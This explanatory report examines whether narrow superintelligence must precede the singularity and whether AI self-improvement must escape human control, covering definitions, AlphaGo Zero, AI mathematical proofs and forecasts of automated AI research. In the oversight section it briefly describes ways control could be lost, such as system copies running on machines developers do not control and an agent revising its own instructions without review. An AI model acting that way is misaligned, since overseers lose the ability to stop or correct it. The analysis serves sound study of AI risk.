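# Must narrow superintelligence come before the singularity, and must the singularity come from AI that improves itself beyond human control?

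## What do the claims say?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical future break in the pace of change, after which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), by the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, popularized the word. Vinge cited an earlier use by John von Neumann, one of the founders of computer science. According to his colleague Stanislaw Ulam, von Neumann thought that accelerating progress was approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. The British statistician I. J. Good later argued, in 1965, that a clever enough machine would design machines better than itself. People have since used the word for several quite different events.

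Three claims about how a singularity could happen recur in arguments over AI. The ordering claim is that narrow superintelligence, meaning AI that is superhuman in only some fields, must come first. The self-improvement claim is that a singularity requires AI that helps make better AI. The control claim is that this improvement must also run beyond human control. A person can accept one claim and reject the others. Much of the disagreement depends on what people mean by "singularity", "narrow" and "self-improvement".

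### Four senses of "singularity"

In an essay published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), the AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky sorted discussion of the singularity into three schools: accelerating change, the event horizon and the intelligence explosion. He gave each school a core claim and a bolder "strong" claim. He thought the core claims supported one another but the strong claims tended to conflict.

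Accelerating change is the school of the inventor Ray Kurzweil. It holds that technological progress speeds up further progress, so people now alive will see more change than they would expect from the past. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2010) summarises the mechanism, which Kurzweil named the law of accelerating returns. Each stage of progress supplies better tools for the next. As a technology such as computing becomes more cost-effective, people put more resources into it, so its growth accelerates. When one method reaches its limit, as the shrinking of transistors eventually must, a new method takes over. The school's strong claim is that the resulting curves are smooth enough to put dates on future inventions. A summary on the forum LessWrong gives Kurzweil's date for the singularity as 2045. The core claim does not require a superhuman machine, since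 engineers using this year's computers to design next year's would be enough.

For Vinge, by contrast, the singularity is the point at which people must throw away their existing models of the world, and its cause is the creation of minds more intelligent than human ones. He wrote that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He called superhuman intelligence "the essence" of the singularity, and without it he expected only a glut of technical riches that nobody would properly absorb. Yudkowsky calls this view the "event horizon", and Sandberg calls it the "prediction horizon". Its strong version is that nobody can foresee anything beyond the singularity, just as nobody can predict the moves of the chess computer Deep Blue without playing as well as it does. The analogy supports only a weaker claim, because a spectator who cannot guess any of Deep Blue's moves can still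 guess that it will win.

The idea of an intelligence explosion goes back to Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest human being at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better machine than people can, that machine could design one better still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Yudkowsky compared the strong form of this idea to a nuclear chain reaction. The outcome depends on how many further improvements of similar size each improvement sets off on average. If the average is one half, a single improvement leads to half an improvement, then a quarter, then an eighth, and the total, including the first, approaches two. If the average is above one, each round brings more improvement than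 the last until the process reaches a physical limit.

Current writers apply the term "intelligence explosion" more widely than Good did. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes explosions by what AI has to improve: software alone, software and chip technology, or both plus chip production. The explosion also need not be unbounded. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, interviewed in 80,000 Hours' *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, cited a rule of thumb from his colleague Tom Davidson, who thinks the most likely outcome is roughly five years of AI progress within one calendar year, followed by a plateau. In all these uses, AI speeds up AI progress so much that years of advances happen in months or less, and "intelligence explosion" has that meaning from here on.

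A mathematical singularity is a property of an equation. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, starts from a standard model in which an AI system's capability, A, grows at a rate that depends on its present level:

dA/dt = k × A^p

Here k is a constant, and the power p (Ord uses a different letter) determines the curve's shape. When p is 1, growth is exponential and every doubling takes equally long. When p is 2, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes a year, the second takes six months and the third takes three, so infinitely many doublings fit into two years and the curve goes vertical at the end of that time. For any p above 1, the curve goes vertical at some finite date.

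Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects capability to actually reach infinity. If a model's curve goes vertical at some date, something outside the model must take over before then, and physicists interpret singularities in their own models in much the same way. He also shows that growth can overtake every exponential and still be finite at every date, so even a very fast intelligence explosion need not contain a mathematical singularity. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) point out in *From AGI to ASI*, a report mainly by researchers at Google DeepMind, that people commonly write "the Singularity" for the outcome of any rapid AI take-off, whether or not its curve has a mathematical singularity.

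"Singularity" has other meanings besides these four. Sandberg counted nine in all, including the mere emergence of superintelligence, a shift to new forms of social or biological organisation, and a crisis brought on by growing complexity. Another is an inflexion point at which change stops speeding up and begins to slow, which is nearly the opposite of what most people have in mind. He found three main groupings, the same three that Yudkowsky had identified: accelerating change, the prediction horizon and the intelligence explosion. He listed infinite progress separately and remarked that few if any people find it plausible. Writers, including Vinge, often mix the meanings.

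Mixing these claims causes errors, and Yudkowsky gave an example. Suppose a forecaster extends Moore's law, the long exponential improvement in computer hardware, to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. The forecaster assumes that the future stays predictable, which contradicts the strong event-horizon claim. The forecaster also assumes that progress follows the same trend after machines take over the research, which contradicts the strong intelligence-explosion claim.

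### Narrow and general superintelligence

"Superhuman" can describe a system's performance on one task or on many. *Levels of AGI* (Morris et al., 2023) rates performance, or how good a system is, separately from generality, or how wide a range of tasks it covers. A system can therefore reach the highest level of performance while covering a single task. The word "superintelligence" tends to blur performance and generality.

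Genewein and colleagues build on it. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system at roughly the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks, and artificial superintelligence as one with superhuman abilities across virtually all tasks and domains of human interest. They don't count AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, or AlphaFold, which predicts the structures of proteins, as artificial superintelligence because each is superhuman in only one domain. In this report, both count as narrow superintelligence, which means an AI system that far exceeds the best humans in one field or a few, but not across most intellectual work. General superintelligence far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work.

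The claim that narrow superintelligence must come first depends partly on how general superintelligence is defined. The more a definition demands, the longer general superintelligence takes to develop, and the more time there is for narrow systems to arrive before it. Genewein and colleagues use a very demanding definition, under which a system must reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010.

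The other border is also unclear. They expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks, since current models already are, and they warn that abilities may stay uneven across tasks. A system that is superhuman at forty things and mediocre at sixty fits neither category well. The word "field" can also be broad or narrow. Go is one field, and people ordinarily call AI research one too, although it includes programming, running experiments, choosing problems and judging which results to trust.

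### Recursive self-improvement and the closed loop

Ord uses "recursive self-improvement" to mean any process in which AI contributes to making better AI that can then contribute more, not just a program rewriting its own code. People may still do almost all of the work, the AI may edit its own files or build an entirely new system, and the gains may accelerate sharply or peter out. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise allows for a research operation that combines AI agents, people, automated tests and computing infrastructure. It usefully adds that a growing AI share of the work is not enough, because the improvements from one round have to raise the capacity for the next.

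The AI company Anthropic reserves the same term for the far end of that range. Its *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes recursive self-improvement as an AI system "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor", and calls getting there "closing the loop". Recursive self-improvement has already begun in Ord's sense but not in Anthropic's. In this report, "closed loop" means the strict sense, in which AI designs and builds its successor with no human work, and "recursive self-improvement" means the wide one.

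There are many arrangements in between. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, grades them by how people are involved. At the lowest grade, a person reviews every change. At the middle grade, the system generates its own signal of success, for instance by running the code it has written, while people audit the outcomes and decide what to deploy. At the top grade, the system generates, validates and applies its improvements with no human review. Nearly all of the surveyed work falls in the middle grade. The survey equates its top grade with Anthropic's phrase, but the two are not exactly the same, because an agent that revised its own instructions without review would reach the top grade without having built a successor.

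Some authors define recursive self-improvement by what improves rather than by who does the work. *ReSI* (2026), a paper on AI safety, relays the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's distinction between three kinds of system: one that merely modifies itself, one that gets better within a fixed algorithm, and one in which each version is better than the last at improving the next. He counts only the third kind as recursive.

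In his 80,000 Hours interview, Ord described how ideas about self-improving AI have changed. Good's process begins with a machine that already surpasses everyone at everything, so human researchers have to build that machine without its help. Around 2000, Yudkowsky proposed a less demanding start: a system below the human level in general but good at improving its own code, which it would do repeatedly until its other abilities followed. AI companies now describe a business with thousands of human researchers, in which AI contributes a little at first and eventually does most of the research. Ord's early example is an AI system at Google DeepMind that found a slightly faster way to multiply matrices, the basic operation of AI chips, for a gain he loosely put at one part in a thousand.

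### Human oversight and human control

People can stop taking part in AI development and still keep oversight and control of it. Human oversight means that people can see and judge what AI systems do in developing their successors. Human control means that people can in fact stop, redirect or reverse that development.

The literature on oversight does not always separate monitoring a system from being able to intervene in it. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) defines a human overseer as someone who is systematically prepared, and in a position, to do both so as to reduce the system's risks substantially. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which came out of a cross-disciplinary seminar, describes oversight as "a control and safety layer". Combining the two makes sense for everyday systems, where the person who watches the screen also has the stop button. But *Design Considerations for Human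 Oversight of AI* (2025) adopts a list from earlier work that treats them as separate requirements for an effective overseer. The list has "epistemic access" (knowing what is going on), "causal power" (being able to change it), self-control and fitting intentions.

It is useful to separate understanding from the ability to stop the work when AI builds AI, because people can have one without the other. A laboratory might be able to cut the power at any moment even though nobody on its staff understands what the latest system has changed in the next one. Or its engineers might follow every step in accurate logs but be unable to halt the work, because copies of the system run on machines they do not control.

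A closed loop settles neither question. Anthropic imagines a future in which AI systems run the laboratory and people move most of their effort into oversight and verification. In that future, it says, people could also lose control if small departures from what developers intended compounded from one generation of models to the next.

### The three claims, and how strong each is

All three claims contain the word "must", which can mean different things. A claim may be true by definition, in which case agreeing on the definitions settles it. It may say that the way AI works makes a step necessary, and then one workable route to a singularity without that step is enough to refute it. Or "must" may be an exaggeration of "very probably will". Exceptions don't refute that kind of claim, and only evidence about how AI is developing can make it more or less likely.

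The ordering claim, that narrow superintelligence must come before the singularity, can itself be read in two ways. On the weak reading, some narrow superintelligence must exist first, even if it contributes nothing to the singularity. A Go program that nobody uses for research would satisfy this reading. On the strong reading, an AI that is superhuman at AI research, but not in general, must come first and then do the work that leads to the singularity. Yudkowsky's early picture is the closest precursor to the strong reading, although his starting system needed only to be good at improving itself, not superhuman. Good's argument contains no such stage.

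The weak reading is true by definition if the singularity means the passage from superhuman skill in some fields to superhuman skill in nearly all. To establish it as a requirement without relying on that definition, one would have to show that machines cannot surpass people in every field at once, perhaps because only some fields offer clear rules and quick feedback. Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks already, which supports only the claim that narrow superintelligence will probably come first. To establish the strong reading as a requirement, one would have to show instead that general superintelligence is too hard for human researchers to build unless AI first surpasses them at research.

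The self-improvement claim is that a singularity requires recursive self-improvement. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) defines the singularity as the end state of an intelligence explosion, and recursive self-improvement as the mechanism that drives the explosion. By those definitions, nothing reached another way would count as a singularity. The meaning of "intelligence explosion" adopted above, AI-driven acceleration of AI progress, also implies recursive self-improvement in the wide sense, though not a closed loop. If "singularity" instead means accelerating change or a prediction horizon, the definition doesn't settle whether self-improvement is required, and Vinge himself listed routes to superhuman intelligence other than AI. Someone who thinks it is required even in those senses might argue that human researchers think at a fixed speed, and that no sufficiently sharp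 break can come while they set the pace. The weaker claim, that self-improvement is the likely route, allows that other routes exist but holds that AI that improves AI will probably get there first.

The control claim is that the self-improvement behind a singularity must run beyond human control. The founding texts differ on whether loss of control is part of the idea. Vinge wrote of a runaway "beyond any hope of control", whereas Good attached the condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to control it. To claim that control must fail, one needs a reason it cannot be kept, for example that people cannot evaluate changes as fast as machines make them. The weaker claim that control is likely to fail needs only a reason why it often would, such as competition between developers who each gain by checking less. If a company kept control through every round of improvement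 and lost it only after the finished system was deployed, that would not support the control claim, which is about the improvement itself.

Each claim can fare differently under different senses of "singularity", because the senses count different events.

| Sense | What counts as a singularity | What is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Exponential or faster growth of technology, with economic and social change to match | One great invention that leaves the general pace as it was |
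| Prediction horizon | A change, usually the arrival of smarter-than-human minds, past which people's models no longer foretell the future | Fast growth that forecasters can still extrapolate |
| Intelligence explosion | AI-driven acceleration of AI progress that packs years of advance into months or less | AI that helps with AI research while progress keeps its old speed |
| Mathematical singularity | A growth curve that reaches infinity at a finite date, a sign that the model must fail before then | Any growth, however fast, that stays finite at every date |

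## Has narrow superintelligence already arrived, and what followed from it?

Machines overtook the best human players at chess in 1997 and at Go in 2016. Neither event set off an intelligence explosion, which is what "singularity" means in this section unless otherwise stated. These early systems fit the weak reading of the ordering claim, that narrow superintelligence only has to come first, because each excelled at something that had no bearing on how people build AI. The models of 2025 and 2026 differ because the systems with the best results can also write programs and read research papers.

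### Deep Blue and AlphaGo

In May 1997, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov by 3½ points to 2½ over six games. Its custom chips examined up to 200 million positions a second. A formula scored each position on thousands of features, such as the safety of the king. IBM's engineers designed and tuned that formula with help from grandmasters. To make Deep Blue stronger, they had to improve the chips or the formula themselves, because the machine could only produce chess moves.

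Deep Blue's one-point win is weak evidence of narrow superintelligence, which requires a system to far exceed the best humans. *Levels of AGI* rates Stockfish, a later chess program, as "superhuman", its top level, and Deep Blue one level below. Chess programs soon widened their lead over humans. In 2006 Deep Fritz, running on a personal computer, beat the world champion Vladimir Kramnik 4–2.

Go is harder for a machine to search than chess. A player typically has about 250 legal moves, compared with about 35 in chess, so the number of possible continuations grows much faster. The London company DeepMind trained its program AlphaGo on about 30 million positions from games between strong human players, then let it improve by playing against itself. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players of his generation, by four games to one.

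### Self-improvement inside the rules of Go

Silver and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, did away with the human games. Their program, AlphaGo Zero, started with the rules and random play. Its neural network looked at a board and made two estimates: how promising each move was, and how likely the player to move was to win. Before every move the program used those estimates to guide 1,600 simulated continuations. Looking ahead in this way usually produced a better choice than the network's first guess. The program played both sides until the game ended and the rules determined the winner, and then training adjusted the network to reduce this quantity:

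(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a)

Here z is the result of the game (1 for a win, −1 for a loss) and v is the result the network predicted, so the first term shrinks as its predictions improve. In the second term, p(a) is the probability the network first gave to move a, and π(a) is the probability after looking ahead. That term shrinks as the first probabilities get closer to the later ones. (The full formula has another term that keeps the network's internal numbers small.) A better network improved the next round of looking ahead, which gave the network stronger play to imitate.

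AlphaGo Zero improved very quickly at first. After 36 hours of training, it surpassed the version that had beaten Lee. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it beat that version by 100 games to nil. Silver and colleagues then trained a larger network for 40 days. On the Elo scale, where a lead of 400 points means odds of about ten to one, it finished at 5,185, compared with 3,739 for the version that beat Lee and 4,858 for AlphaGo Master, a stronger version from early 2017. DeepMind reported that the larger network reached Master's level after 21 days, so it gained only about 330 points in the remaining 19.

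The engineers kept AlphaGo Zero's learning method, network size, number of simulations and chips as they had set them. As the program grew stronger, it produced better practice games, but it could not enlarge its network or invent a better way to learn. Because its algorithm stayed fixed, it was not recursive in Yampolskiy's sense. In Yudkowsky's chain-reaction terms, each improvement eventually set off less than one further improvement of similar size. Go also has a ceiling, perfect play, though nobody knows how close the program came to it.

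Skill at Go could not help anyone design AI, because the program's only output was a move on a 19-by-19 board. Every game of Go also ends with an indisputable result that the learner gets without extra work, which is rare in research. An AI experiment takes computing time, and people may need months to decide whether its result matters. The training method proved useful elsewhere, but researchers had to adapt it. DeepMind's staff applied it to chess and the Japanese game shogi, and in 2022 they recast matrix multiplication as a game and used the same approach to find faster procedures. This small contribution to computing came from the training method, not from skill at Go.

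### AlphaFold

DeepMind built AlphaFold for a scientific problem, predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence. It was tested in a blind contest in 2020, on structures that laboratories had measured but not yet published. Its median score was 92.4 out of 100, and the organisers treated a score of about 90 as comparable to a laboratory measurement. "Superhuman" means something slightly different here, because no scientist could ever work out such shapes by inspection. AlphaFold instead surpassed earlier programs and replaced some laboratory work that could take months or years.

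AlphaFold 2 learned from about 170,000 protein structures that experimenters had collected over decades. Its developers also had it predict some 350,000 more, kept the predictions with the highest confidence scores and trained a new version on the enlarged set. This step of self-improvement happened once. In 2022 DeepMind and its partners released predictions for more than 200 million proteins. Biology did not speed up in proportion, because researchers still have to find out what a protein does and whether a drug that binds to it helps patients, and clinical trials take years. Better protein structures also did not make it easier to build the next AI system.

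### Mathematics moves to general-purpose models

In 2024 the leading AI systems in competition mathematics were still specialists. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together reached silver-medal standard at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. In July 2025 general-purpose language models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 points out of 42, enough for gold. The olympiad's coordinators graded Google DeepMind's answers, and former medallists graded OpenAI's. Some school students got full marks, so neither model was superhuman yet.

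The results of 2026 concerned problems that no person had solved. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, OpenAI announced on 20 May that a language model had settled the Erdős unit distance conjecture, the first time such a model had resolved a fairly famous problem. In August Anthropic reported that it had asked its model Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, and that Claude had failed but had found a new result about the function the hypothesis concerns. Scientific American reported that Claude tried 650 ideas that did not work and delegated the vetting to 60 subordinate copies of itself, while the staff offered little beyond encouragement. Two of Anthropic's mathematicians examined the result, and Claude and another employee translated it into Lean, a programming language for proofs. A small program at the core of Lean accepts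 a proof only if every step follows from the axioms.

On 8 September OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which is about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. The proof came with a Lean version, but Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, found that the Lean version does not match the written argument. Hansen still thinks the Lean code solves the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, so the mismatch is more of a problem for the paper than for the result. On the same day Terence Tao (2026), a mathematician at UCLA, praised a related result by Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, which he said contained "significant AI input". The two had worked with several general-purpose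 models, including Claude and OpenAI's Codex.

OpenAI then published hundreds of results on 6 October. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly dispatch on mathematics and AI, counted 377 and reported that almost all of them came from a simple prompt. Understanding AI put the number at 706. OpenAI also says that its model has proved part of another Millennium problem, on Yang–Mills theory in physics. Hindustan Times reported that the company has kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of physicists reviews it. The result cannot count as evidence of superhuman ability until outsiders can read the proof.

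### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, is that all non-trivial zeros of the zeta function lie on a single line in the complex plane. If it is true, the number of primes up to any given point stays very close to a known estimate. On 20 November 2026 Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved it and a more general version. He released 17 million lines of Lean but no conventional paper.

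A valid Lean proof can still prove the wrong theorem, so both the statement and the reasoning need checking. Volunteers had checked both within about a day. According to *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a joint statement by the Lean and Mathlib communities dated 21 November, the wording of the hypothesis comes from a shared mathematical library and experts have vetted it. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same output. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem is exactly the one in the library, and several separately written checkers accepted the proof. Two of those checkers come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Andrew Sutherland recorded that all 175,187 modules compiled without an error and found that the main theorems rest only on Lean's three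 standard axioms. He ran his checks with Claude Code, an Anthropic product, but this matters less because other people reached the same verdict with their own tools.

Hansen's objection to the Navier–Stokes proof barely applies here, because he compared a written argument with its Lean translation, and Alpöge published no written argument that could differ from the code. AI proofs checked in Lean also have a good record. On the day of the announcement, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) noted in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that nobody had yet had to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate, although several without one had failed.

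Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, cut the proof to about 76,000 lines by 25 November, and that the mathematician Michael Rubinstein finished checking the shorter version a day later. A readable explanation is still incomplete, as the short derivation Olga Holtz (2026) gave on 2 December in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* leaves one essential bound unproved. The Clay Institute's conditions for recognising a solution include publication and at least two years of scrutiny, according to Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*.

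Two other claims from the same day have less support. Alpöge and Buckmaster say they have shown that a fluid can reach infinite speed with no outside force. Their proof depends on a numerical certificate that they had not released when Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* covered their work. The mathematician Alessandro Masullo wrote a rival proof of the Riemann hypothesis without AI. TechRadar's *Claude may have solved a $1 million math problem* says that several people using AI have found potential problems in it.

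Claude's share of the credit for the Riemann proof is harder to establish than the proof's correctness. Alpöge chose the line of attack and steered Claude towards a simpler setting that he already understood. He wrote that Claude then "far outpaced me near the finish line", and he admits that he has not yet mastered some of the mathematics it used. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the number theorist who blogs as Persiflage (2026) assumed that Alpöge's skill with AI and better models with more computing power both played a part, but could not say how much each contributed. The proof therefore shows what an expert and a model can do together. The August result and OpenAI's October results are better evidence of what models can do nearly alone, and they too go beyond what mathematicians had managed.

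Together, these results are strong evidence that AI is now superhuman at finding proofs, but weaker evidence that it is superhuman at mathematics as a whole, which also includes choosing good questions and explaining why the answers are true.

### Cyber tasks

Computer security has seen a similar move from specialised tools to general-purpose models. In June 2025 an automated system from the security company XBOW, built on general-purpose language models, reached the top of the US leaderboard on HackerOne, a platform through which companies reward outsiders for reporting flaws in their software. XBOW's staff reviewed the findings before submitting them, and the companies concerned decided which reports to accept. Rank depends on the number of accepted reports as well as their seriousness, and a machine can work on many targets at once without tiring. First place therefore shows that XBOW's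 system was more productive than the human competitors, but not that it could find flaws the best of them would have missed.

### Broad competence came first

In chess, Go and protein folding, people built a machine for one task, and it surpassed everyone at that task. The mathematical results of 2026 came from Claude and OpenAI's models, which could converse, translate and write software before they were superhuman at anything in mathematics. So a system can be broadly competent first and then become superintelligent in one field, while remaining general.

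This weakens the lesson people might draw from AlphaGo Zero, that superhuman skill in one field stays in that field. A Go program cannot work on AI, but a model that proves theorems can also write the code for an AI experiment. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Yudkowsky's argument that the methods behind the proof should make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including making better AI. Understanding AI considers the possibility that the ability carries over to little besides abstract subjects such as mathematics and coding, so that a model could solve the hardest problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. Even an ability that extended only from mathematics to coding would reach some of the work that matters for self-improvement, because coding is a large part of AI research.

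### Does a calculator count?

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam (2026) argues that narrow superintelligence is already here, but without an intelligence explosion. He accepts that AI is helping to improve itself, but estimates that this feedback would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself.

One objection is that his claim is too easy to satisfy. A pocket calculator multiplies ten-digit numbers faster and more reliably than any person alive. If that is narrow superintelligence, then it arrived decades before Deep Blue, and the ordering claim means only that arithmetic machines came before the singularity. *Levels of AGI* avoids this by classing calculator software as "no AI", but the label does not explain the difference. A better reason to exclude calculators is that they carry out procedures people already knew in full, whereas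 AlphaGo Zero found strong moves that nobody had taught it. Deep Blue falls between the two, since people wrote its rules for judging positions and the machine supplied the speed.

The objection seriously weakens any claim based on chess alone, but it does much less to weaken one based on research mathematics, where Claude had no known procedure to carry out faster. The weak reading is true so far however narrow superintelligence is defined. Narrow superintelligence has existed for generations if calculators count, and since AlphaGo Zero at the latest on a strict definition.

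### Why coming first is not enough

One event can precede another without being necessary for it. Deep Blue came before the smartphone, but smartphones would have arrived without it. To show that narrow superintelligence is a requirement, we would have to show that general superintelligence could not have come about without it, and we can't establish that from a single history.

The limited evidence suggests a loose connection. Today's general-purpose models descend mainly from work on predicting text, which did not depend on Deep Blue's chess or AlphaFold's proteins. They do owe something to the research that produced AlphaGo, because developers now train them by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, much as AlphaGo Zero learned from games with a clear winner. Without AlphaGo, this training method might have come later, but there is no obvious reason why it would never have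 come. The method would also work just as well if no program had ever beaten a Go champion.

Narrow superintelligence clearly comes before the singularity only in some senses of "singularity". It does if the term means an intelligence explosion, or a prediction horizon created by the arrival of minds that surpass people across the board. If the term means accelerating change, the order is doubtful, because the trends that Kurzweil extrapolates began long before any machine was superhuman at an intellectual task. The strong reading requires an AI that is superhuman at AI research, and chess, Go, protein structure and number theory provide no example of one.

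## In what order do the competing views expect the milestones to come?

The competing views differ on what will lead up to an intelligence explosion, which is what "singularity" means here unless otherwise stated. Many forecasters expect AI to become superhuman at AI research within a few years, before it surpasses people at most other work. Others expect general ability to come first, or a large collection of specialised systems, or an economy that AI has already transformed.

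### AI research first

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) argue in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that AI companies may well automate their own research before most other work. The authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the neural networks behind current AI, and senior staff at OpenAI and Anthropic. They point out that AI research happens mostly on computers and that much of it has a clear measure of success, such as whether a change makes training cheaper. A company that automates this research gains a large advantage over its rivals. AI companies also understand their own work better than other people's and have more data on it.

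AI already beats experts at some of this work. Chan and colleagues cite AI systems that found better solutions to a problem in AI safety than human experts had, and others that sometimes predicted more accurately than experts which research ideas would succeed. But OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days.

Chan and colleagues base their dates on data from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR measures how long a skilled person would need for the tasks a system can complete. That length at first doubled about every seven months, and since 2024 about every three months. If the faster trend continues, by mid-2028 AI will be able to complete projects that take experts several months. Chan and colleagues call such extrapolations tentative and warn that limited computing power or tasks that are hard to automate could slow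 progress.

The most detailed version of this order comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025), a computer model of AI progress, tracks five milestones.

| Milestone | What the AI can do |
|---|---|
| Automated coder | Replace all the programmers at a leading AI company, which would rather lose them than stop using AI for coding |
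| Superhuman AI researcher | Do all AI research, with judgement equal to the best human researcher's |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | Exceed the company's best human researcher by twice as much as that person exceeds the median one |
| Top-expert-dominating AI | Equal or beat the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Artificial superintelligence | Exceed the best humans by twice as much as they exceed the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

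An automated coder lets a company write its experiments faster, but the company still has limited computing power to run them. Further gains depend on what the forecasters call research taste, the skill of choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. Once AI matches the best human researcher in taste, the company no longer needs people for research. Superintelligence follows within months in some simulations, while in others the acceleration fades and superintelligence doesn't arrive until more computing power is available.

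Despite its name, the superhuman AI researcher only has to equal the best human in taste. The superintelligent AI researcher fits the strong reading of the ordering claim better.

Part of the order follows from the definitions. An AI that equals top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks equals top AI researchers too, unless AI research is one of the rare exceptions. The superhuman AI researcher is therefore unlikely to arrive later than the expert-dominating AI, though the two could arrive together. The definitions don't determine whether a *superintelligent* AI researcher comes before the expert-dominating AI, as the strong reading requires. The model can't settle this either, because it mainly simulates the automation of AI research, and its developers say they convert the results into general ability only very roughly.

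If there is a narrow stage, it could be short. Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, replaced one of Kokotajlo's estimates, the rate at which AI improves at research taste, with his own lower figure. This increased the time from automated coder to artificial superintelligence from one year to 1.75 years. Chan and colleagues allow for a much longer gap, because they think AI could be superhuman in fields such as mathematics and computer security long before it is superhuman in general. That supports the weak reading, although neither mathematics nor computer security is AI research.

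### How the forecasts have moved

The AI Futures Project has revised its dates repeatedly. Its December 2025 model put full coding automation three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027*, the scenario it published in April 2025. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved the dates earlier. Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder, the date by which he gives it a 50% chance of arriving, went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's went from early 2032 to mid-2030.

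In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added a simpler calculation. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers at AI companies twice as fast, and that an automated coder would correspond to a twentyfold speed-up. He also estimated that the gain (the multiple minus one) was doubling every five months. The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months. That puts the automated coder in spring 2028.

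On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now thought the superhuman AI researcher, a later milestone, would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed progress substantially. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given it even odds of arriving before 2029. They changed their minds because METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, and had guessed that AI caused roughly 80% of the acceleration. They warned that their modelling might contain errors because they had published quickly, but they doubted that any error would overturn the main conclusions.

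METR's estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace. METR also observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Outsiders therefore can't check the part of the report that matters most to the forecast. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat less than 50%.

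In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that such forecasts rely on the wrong measurements, because benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong. According to Naam, data from inside OpenAI and Google show that AI can complete only much shorter tasks in real work than on benchmarks. He also found that, from June to October, the length of task OpenAI's systems complete with 80% success grew far more slowly than the forecasts implied.

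This is a serious objection to the predicted dates, but a weaker one to the predicted order. If messy work slows the automation of AI research, it should slow the automation of most other jobs too. The order would look wrong if AI took over most office work in other industries while AI companies still depended on human researchers. Supporters of this order don't claim that it is necessary. Chan and colleagues say only that AI research "may well" come first, and the AI Futures Project gives probabilities. The project has changed its dates by years but kept the same order. This doesn't confirm the order, because the forecasters built it into their model.

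### What AI researchers told interviewers

A small interview study gives some idea of how widely AI researchers share this expectation. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger invited 182 researchers and interviewed the 25 who agreed, in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits. The 40-to-60-minute interviews covered what automated AI research might look like, how companies would use it and what risks it carried.

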